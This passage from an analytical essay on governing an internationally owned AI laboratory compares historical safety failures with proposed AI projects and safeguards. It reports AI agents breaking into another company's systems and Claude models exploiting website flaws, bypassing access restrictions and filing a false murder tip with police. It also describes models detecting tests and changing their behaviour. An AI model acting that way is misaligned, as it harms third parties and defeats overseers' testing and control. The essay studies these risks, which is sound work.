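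METR's remit did not cover how OpenAI handled the incident, and this is the most important limit for judging safety culture. Only OpenAI has explained why staff let the test continue on 27 June and why the warning from May went no further. The Rogers Commission, by contrast, could question NASA's managers about the night before the Challenger launch. According to The Decoder, METR had urged companies before its report on the break-in to keep systematic records of such incidents and ideally to let independent researchers investigate the causes of the worst ones.

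In October a dispute over communication with METR became public. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reported the company's statement that they had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Korbak, however, said the stated reason was how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies to keep AI systems monitorable. In their letter, the researchers said that he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believed that OpenAI had put its short-term interests ahead of safety.

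The Wall Street Journal first reported the dismissals. OpenAI did not publish details of what the three had shared, so outsiders cannot tell who is right. A company has good reason to protect information about its models, particularly details that would help an attacker. But the three also said they feared that OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had made colleagues less willing to disagree openly about safety, which could happen even if the company had followed its rules. Michel Claessens and other former staff made similar complaints about ITER, which seven governments own.

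### Anthropic's incidents and its risk report

Agents from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also acted against real systems during cybersecurity exercises. Anthropic judged that Claude's actions were misaligned but narrow in scope. Each incident involved a single copy of Claude, which kept trying to solve the exercise and did not hide what it had done. This was milder than the behaviour of OpenAI's agents. But in one experiment, Anthropic's researchers edited a record of one incident to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation, and Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions.

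On 9 October 2026 Anthropic disclosed further incidents on real websites, some run by federal, state and local governments. *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (IANS, 2026) reports that models exploited basic software flaws, submitted forms they should not have, and got around restrictions on access to public data. Anthropic called these actions unintended. Moon (2026) described them more bluntly in *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites*.

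In one case Anthropic asked a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a page about an unsolved murder, the model filled in a police form and claimed to have seen someone who matched the suspect's description, although the page gave no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had forbidden the model to log in, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out forms in general.

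The Philadelphia police dated the fake murder tip to 18 July. Their system marked it as spam and nobody investigated it, so it did little harm. The police nevertheless called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", and the public did not hear of it for twelve weeks. Anthropic notified the agencies involved and briefed the White House. It also turned off live internet access for all its internal tests until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour. Anthropic took this broad precaution without an order from a regulator, even though the incidents had caused little damage. Slashdot's *Claude Sent Police a Fake Murder Tip* (2026) reported that the White House was now requiring AI companies to report security incidents.

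Besides reporting incidents, Anthropic publishes assessments of the risks from its models. One danger it considers is that AI will speed up AI research so much that safety work cannot keep pace. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company wrote in its August 2026 risk report that AI was making its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe AI had doubled the pace.

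METR reviewed the August report in November 2026 and judged that it had understated the acceleration. In a separate assessment that month, with access to internal data, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the increase probably came from AI's help with research. The two figures do not directly contradict each other, because Anthropic's compares research with and without AI, while METR's compares the pace of improvement in two periods. Outsiders cannot easily settle the question, because Anthropic withheld most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

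METR could criticise the August report but had no power to stop any work. It had also reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February report, and METR (2026) expected the company to revise the public version along the lines they had discussed. So Anthropic seems to accept some outside correction, but it decides what reviewers may see and publish.

### Comparing the companies

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, publishes an *AI Safety Index* of the leading AI companies. Its staff collect evidence from public documents and a questionnaire sent to the companies, and a panel of independent experts grades each company in six areas, such as risk assessment and information sharing. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI received the highest grade, a C+, and Google DeepMind received a C. The other five companies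 received a D or lower.

Google DeepMind objected to an earlier edition because it left out much of the company's safety work. The index does depend heavily on what companies choose to publish, and the institute has its own views on how they should behave. The grades measure policies and disclosure better than they predict incidents. The two companies with the highest grades in December 2025 were the ones whose agents broke into other organisations' systems the following year.

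That does not mean they are less careful than their rivals. Companies that monitor their models closely and publish what they find will seem to have more incidents than companies that do neither. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment of the dangers from AI agents inside AI companies. According to The Decoder, the report documented dozens of further incidents across the major companies. Secret accidents distort the records of private companies as well as those of states, and nobody knows how many incidents the less open companies have had.

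The known incidents at AI companies became public much faster than most of the government failures described earlier. The American government hid the Green Run for 37 years, while OpenAI admitted responsibility for the break-in a day after finding the evidence. But Hugging Face had already announced the attack and was investigating it, so OpenAI would have found it hard to stay silent. The false police tip is a better test of voluntary disclosure because no outsider had traced it to Anthropic. CERN, an intergovernmental body, was also quick to disclose, explaining its magnet accident the next day.

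## What the cases predict about an internationally owned AI lab

Warnings came before both the break-in at Hugging Face and the magnet failure at CERN, although a private company was responsible for the break-in and a group of governments for the magnet failure. The table compares these and ten other cases on six conditions that might explain how they turned out. "Joint" means that several governments owned the project.

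| Case | Rival or deadline | Secrecy | Outside regulator able to stop it | Earlier warnings | Theory to check against | Cost of stopping | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Igniting the air, 1942–45 (state) | War | High | None | Investigated | Good | High | No harm |
| Hand experiments at Los Alamos, 1945–46 (state) | War, then little | High | None | Rule changed, method kept | Good | Low after the war | Two deaths |
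| Hanford iodine, 1944–49 (state) | War, then Soviet rivalry | High | None | Releases cut, then safeguards switched off | Partial | Low for the Green Run | Public exposed |
| Chernobyl, 1986 (state) | Output targets | High | None independent | Known, not acted on | Good | High | Reactor exploded |
| Space Shuttle, 1986 and 2003 (state) | Flight schedule | Low | None | Accepted as normal | Poor | High | Two crews lost |
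| NASA spacesuit, 2013 (state) | Scarce crew time | Low | None | Misdiagnosed | Partial | Low | Near-drowning |
| Black holes at CERN, 2008 (joint) | Little | Low | None | Investigated | Good | High | No harm |
| CERN's magnets, 2008 (joint) | Weak rival | Low | None for this hazard | Recorded, not noticed | Good | Moderate | Machine damaged |
| ITER's assembly, 2022 (joint) | Years late, no close rival | Moderate | Yes | Acted on after a refusal | Good | High | No accident, but not yet running |
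| Halden contracts, 1995–2016 (foundation) | Customers' demands | High | Yes, but unaware | Hidden | Good | Lost contracts | False data |
| Fukushima, 2011 (private) | Little | Moderate | None independent | Known, not acted on | Good | High | Three meltdowns |
| OpenAI's agents, 2026 (private) | Commercial race | Moderate | None | Treated as isolated faults | None | High | Break-in at another company |

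How people handled warnings best separates the cases that ended without harm from those that ended badly. In the three that ended without harm, somebody investigated the danger before the work went ahead, although at ITER it took a regulator's refusal. In the other nine, people missed, misread, hid or overrode a warning. Whether a government or a company owned the project made less difference, since five of the six state-run cases and both private ones ended badly.

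The three joint projects did better, with one accident among them and nobody hurt. But CERN and ITER were also more open than most of the others and had no close rival, so the cases cannot show whether joint ownership helped. A joint AI laboratory might be secretive and have several rivals.

The remaining conditions are weaker guides. Louis Slotin understood criticality very well, and he did his fatal experiment after the wartime deadline had passed. Secrecy explains why faults lasted, as at Halden, better than it explains why they arose. Stopping was expensive in both good and bad cases. Only two of the twelve projects had an outside regulator that could stop them, and only ITER's regulator knew what was wrong.

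Twelve cases prove very little. Suppose a condition unrelated to safety happens to hold in exactly three of them. The chance that these are the three harmless ones is only 1 in 220, but someone who tried six conditions, each with five reasonable definitions, would have 30 chances to find such a match and would find at least one about 13% of the time. The entries for warnings are also the easiest to bias, because investigators search for missed warnings after a disaster but rarely when all goes well.

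### How the proposed laboratories would work

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes the strictest design. One secure facility would be the only place in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Governments would make cloud-computing companies block large training runs elsewhere, and would track the specialised chips needed for them. Scientists' work would be compartmentalised, and they would face background checks, monitoring of their private lives and possible prison sentences for leaks.

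The laboratory would start with models no more capable than existing ones and try to prove them safe before building anything slightly more capable. If it failed, it would stop and wait for a breakthrough. NASA should likewise have required proof that Columbia was safe. But Hausenloy and colleagues do not say who would judge the laboratory's proof, or whether the judge could overrule its managers. Outsiders could do little to help judge it, because the laboratory would vet its research before sharing it even with scientists from member countries.

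MacAskill's plan in the Forethought note is modelled on Intelsat, the international organisation that Western governments set up in the 1960s to run communications satellites. "Intelsat for AGI" would have nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea. It would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than would otherwise happen. MacAskill accepts that this would bring AGI sooner, in return for more control over when to stop.

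The United States would hold 52% of the shares and the other founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries that keep the project's rules, and the remaining 23% would be for sale, including to companies, which would get no votes. The United States could make ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the nine founders.

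The founders' agreement is a more important check than it looks. If companies bought all the shares on sale, and only voting shares counted, the American share of the vote would be

52 ÷ (100 − 23) ≈ 67.5%,

which is enough to pass the two-thirds test without any ally. MacAskill's draft treaty leaves out the founders' agreement and requires only two-thirds of the vote. The draft also counts deploying a model as a major decision, but not starting or halting a training run. The members would have to agree on a general policy for scaling up safely, and anything that policy did not settle would be up to Washington.

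The partners would have one crude means of control. Half the computing power would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding member would have access to kill switches for the data centres. MacAskill includes the switches in case the United States tries to seize the project once it has built AGI. A partner could also use one to stop a dangerous training run, but few leaders would shut down an ally's most valuable machines over a worry that an engineer could not quantify. Switzerland's emergency powers over CERN have the same weakness.

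Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, would give the allies less formal power. The proposal is modelled on the F-35 fighter programme, which the United States led and several allies helped to pay for. The American government would consult its allies and the companies involved, and then decide. Belfield argues that the allies would still restrain the government because they could withdraw, and that having to explain its plans to them would improve its decisions.

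Withdrawal is a poor way to stop a particular experiment, because a government that leaves loses its influence and much of what it has paid for. On the International Space Station, American protests did not stop Russian controllers from docking a faulty cargo ship, and the Americans stayed. Belfield ranks the proposed AI partnership as safer than either a purely American project or a private one, but this ranking is a judgement rather than a measurement, and it depends on the partnership having a clear lead. Other companies' frontier projects would join only in the fourth of five stages, so the race would continue through the first three.

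The European "CERN for AI" that CFG describes would be much more open. The laboratory would need a security reason to keep information secret, and concealing information without one could end a research programme. A board of politicians from the member countries would appoint the executive director and make the biggest decisions, with votes weighted partly by investment. Two boards of independent experts would advise the politicians and audit the laboratory, which would publish parts of some audits.

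Neither expert board could order the laboratory to stop, and CFG proposes no formal outside oversight of the politicians. It suggests that the European Commission might have a tie-breaking seat among them. With that seat, the Commission would help run a laboratory that it also regulates, because it enforces the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. The American Atomic Energy Commission had the same conflict of interest until Congress split it up.

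| Condition | MAGIC | Intelsat for AGI | Allied partnership | CERN for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals | Illegal everywhere | Banned for members, and shut out of AI trade elsewhere | Present until a late stage | Many |
| Secrecy | Very high | Very high | High | Low at first |
| Outside regulator | Not specified | None | Perhaps an international agency | The Commission, possibly also on the board |
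| Response to warnings | Stop unless safety is proven | Follow an agreed policy | Washington decides after consulting | Experts advise politicians |
| Theory to check against | None yet | None yet | None yet | None yet |
| Cost of stopping | Delayed benefits | Lost returns for investors | A smaller lead | Falling further behind |

If its ban held, MAGIC would probably take its time over the dangers its staff recognised but be bad at finding the mistakes they made. If a rival appeared anyway, MAGIC would have both the secrecy and the haste of the Manhattan Project. A European laboratory would be the most likely of the four to discover and admit its faults, but it would be tempted to take risks to catch up, because other labs would not wait for it.

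MacAskill's and Belfield's proposed projects would probably behave much like an American government programme, since the US government would make most daily decisions and private contractors would do the work. NASA is therefore a better guide to them than CERN. The most likely failure is the one that preceded the Challenger launch, when a contractor's engineers objected, its managers gave way to an impatient customer, and the people with final authority never heard about the objections. This prediction would look wrong if allied governments made such a project halt a training run over a disputed warning in its first few years.

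### Would managers force through a fourth test?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, expect any internationally owned AI lab to fail. The book's website describes a hypothetical lab of this kind whose AI safety test has gone wrong three times. Its managers go ahead with a fourth attempt despite their doubts, because another delay would be too embarrassing. The website cites Chernobyl and Challenger as evidence that "three delays seems to be the human limit".

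Chernobyl's operators had attempted their test in 1982, 1984 and 1985, and each time it went ahead but failed. The website lists these attempts in a footnote, but its main text less accurately describes the test as having been aborted three times. The operators were therefore not tired of postponing the test, though they may well have felt pressure to get a result at last.

For Challenger, the number of delays depends on where the count begins. The Rogers Commission recorded that NASA first scheduled the flight for July 1985, then moved it to November and later to January 1986. In the final weeks, NASA postponed it three more times and called off one launch attempt. The website's total of three omits the earliest of those postponements. By any fuller count, managers had already exceeded the supposed limit, most recently on the day before the accident.

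Two disasters cannot establish a limit on how many delays managers will accept, because we would also need to know how often managers delayed a fourth time, or went ahead after three delays and were right to. CERN repeatedly delayed restarting its collider, then limited it to half its design energy. ITER is many years behind schedule and still took its machine apart for repairs.

The evidence better supports the milder claim that people who badly want a result tend to discount a warning as time passes without harm. CERN later postponed its permanent repair because the Higgs boson seemed close, and raised the beam energy partly because two years had gone well. OpenAI restarted its security test two days after discovering that agents had taken over an internal service.

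Repeated AI safety tests also carry a danger that has nothing to do with embarrassment. Suppose an unsafe system has a 20% chance of passing any one test, and its developers make changes between tests that do not fix the underlying fault. The chance that it passes at least once in four attempts is

1 − 0.8⁴ ≈ 59%.

A manager who treated the first passing result as proof of safety would approve most unsafe systems in good faith. A laboratory could guard against this by setting a limit on attempts in advance or by holding some tests back until the end.

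Yudkowsky and Soares have a better argument about who would be in charge. They fear it would be an official who sees approving research as part of the job but who would have to refuse thousands of attractive proposals over several decades. An official with a one-in-a-thousand chance of wrongly approving any given dangerous proposal would have a 63% chance of approving at least one out of a thousand. They admit to knowing less about institutions than about AI. The French regulator's refusal at ITER shows that an official can say no to a prestigious project when refusing is part of the job, which is a reason to have someone outside the laboratory decide what to approve.

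Their central objection is that nobody yet knows how to build such AI safely, whoever is in charge. They compare an international laboratory to a group of alchemists who agree on the best plan for turning lead into gold. No safety record is evidence against this objection, because the nuclear and space programmes attempted things that proved physically possible to do safely most of the time.

### Where AI differs

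Engineers in most of the twelve cases knew from theory what to measure. The Los Alamos physicists could put an upper limit on the energy from burning nitrogen, and CERN's physicists could count cosmic rays. American regulators expect reactor designers to show that large core meltdowns would happen less than once in 10,000 years. Nobody can calculate a comparable figure for misalignment. A safety case is a documented argument that an activity is safe enough to proceed, and *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) accepts that developers cannot yet write a full one for models much more advanced than today's.

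This makes every proposed laboratory more dangerous than it appears in the table, and it weakens regulators in particular. The French authority could refuse ITER because a structural model used out-of-date figures for weight. An AI inspector would more often have to base a refusal on a disputed judgement and defend it against experts who knew the system better. The closest precedent is the Shuttle's seals, where the lack of a theory helped the people who wanted to launch.

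According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026), the most advanced AI models can often detect that they are being tested, and sometimes change their behaviour as a result. Suppose a safe system passes a test 95% of the time and an unsafe one 20% of the time. A safe system is then nearly five times as likely to pass as an unsafe one (0.95 ÷ 0.20). If the unsafe system detects three-quarters of tests and behaves like a safe one in those, it passes about 76% of the time, and the ratio drops to about 1.2.

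An AI system might hide its faults during testing, which a reactor cannot do, so testing may be less useful for AI than the historical cases suggest. The kinds of early warning that mattered most in those cases could also become rarer as models improve. But while nobody could replay the last minute at Chernobyl, investigators can run an AI system thousands of times and read its written reasoning, as METR did after the Hugging Face attack.

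CERN waited for its repairs partly because a second accident would have wrecked its own machine, whereas the worst harm from an AI system could fall on people everywhere. Joint ownership should help modestly, since more of the people at risk would have a government among the owners. MacAskill's nine founding members have about 9% of the world's population, compared with about 4% for the United States alone.

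A worldwide disaster would also leave no chance to learn from it. American criticality specialists learned from earlier accidents, and NASA redesigned its booster joint after losing Challenger. An AI laboratory would have to learn from small failures, and a long period without any could make it careless. Rendall and colleagues warn that apparent success in aligning AI could make governments and companies complacent, as decades without a nuclear war have done.

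AI development is also much faster. France's regulator had a year to consider ITER's application, and ITER's members assess its management every two years. AI companies can release several generations of models in that time. This speed is a bigger problem for an intergovernmental laboratory than for a private one, because its owners must consult one another before they act. If the laboratory really had a monopoly, it could slow its work to the pace of its owners' decisions, and this ability to slow down is MacAskill's main reason for wanting a monopoly. Without one, either the owners would approve work after it was done, or the laboratory would fall behind its competitors while it waited for approval.

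### Hastings-Woodhouse's safeguards

Hastings-Woodhouse designed safeguards for a laboratory run by the US government alone, and most of them address failures in the historical cases. Staff and contractors who disagreed with a safety decision could take their objection to a panel of experts outside their chain of command. They could stay anonymous by having someone else present their case, and they could appeal. The panel would have to resolve the dispute, not just record it.

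NASA needed something like this in 1978, when Leon Ray's superiors apparently never answered the memos about the booster joint. It might also have helped just before the Challenger launch. The Presidential Commission found that the officials who approved the launch did not know that Thiokol's engineers still opposed it, and did not clearly understand a concern from another contractor, Rockwell, about ice on the launch pad.

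Fear of punishment is the main weakness of channels for reporting concerns. Some American agencies have retaliated against people who used them, despite rules against it, and Hastings-Woodhouse wants Congress to strengthen the law that protects whistleblowers. Staff of an international AI laboratory might have no such protection under national law. At ITER, French inspectors could examine the machine but could not protect the job of an employee who criticised it. The AI laboratory's founding treaty would have to protect its whistleblowers.

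For urgent dangers, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying CRITIC, the American system for sending vital intelligence to the president. CRITIC cut the delay from nine and a half hours to less than one in its first year. At OpenAI, people who saw agents communicating in May did not get that information to the leaders who dealt with the July incident. A fast channel would have helped only if those who saw the behaviour had realised it was urgent.

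The pause rules would let any member of the technical staff halt a training run by telling one designated colleague. Any worker on a Toyota factory line can similarly stop production. Raemer Schreiber asked for an observer with this kind of authority at Los Alamos in 1946, after a roomful of people had watched Slotin without objecting. Giving everyone this authority makes it easier to use, though a junior employee might still hesitate to interrupt an admired colleague.

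Extending a pause would require approval from increasingly senior people. This could recreate the problem on Columbia, where engineers had to prove that the Shuttle was unsafe before anyone would help them. Hastings-Woodhouse partly avoids this by requiring the technical team to present a safety case before training resumes. The laboratory should apply that requirement from the first hour, so that a pause continues unless somebody shows that training can safely resume.

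Written limits are not enough by themselves. Chernobyl's operators ran the reactor for more than six hours below the margin at which their instructions required a shutdown. According to the IAEA's advisory group, they could also disable some safety systems and bypass automatic shutdowns by connecting wires to accessible terminals. An AI laboratory's limits would work better if they were enforced by its computers and could not be switched off by the team that wanted to continue past them.

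A civilian board of technical experts would oversee the staff, with power from Congress to approve or forbid the largest training runs and the use of new models inside the laboratory. Moving past a checkpoint would require more than a simple majority. Hastings-Woodhouse copies how members of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board are selected but rejects that board's merely advisory role. The cases support this choice, because the existing board can only publish its concerns about Los Alamos, whereas the French regulator could delay ITER.

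Binding powers would not make the board independent. The president would nominate its members, could weaken it by leaving seats empty, and would probably want the project to succeed quickly. A laboratory with several owners could instead accept the host state's safety law, as ITER did. That works for ITER because France is only one of many countries with a stake. It would work badly for MacAskill's or Belfield's laboratory, where the main host would also be the government in charge. A regulator answering to several countries, or to a country with few shares and no data centres, would be harder for any single owner to control.

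Hastings-Woodhouse also wants a separate team to estimate the probability of catastrophe at each checkpoint, while others decide what to do about it. At NASA, managers' and engineers' estimates of the risk of losing a Shuttle differed by up to a thousandfold, but nobody made the two groups reconcile their figures before Challenger. A separate team would at least have exposed the gap. Such a team would probably estimate AI risk less accurately than Shuttle risk, because it would have no record of comparable failures to learn from.

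Separation may also stop risk assessors and decision-makers from talking to each other. For that reason, a 1983 report by America's National Research Council did not recommend giving the two jobs to different groups, though it did recommend keeping the assessment of risks distinct from decisions about them. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes weekly joint meetings to keep the groups talking. Who funds the risk team may matter as much as where it sits in the organisation. To avoid the conflict of interest that NASA's spacesuit inquiry warned about, the laboratory's owners should fund the team directly, and the managers it assesses should have no say in its budget.
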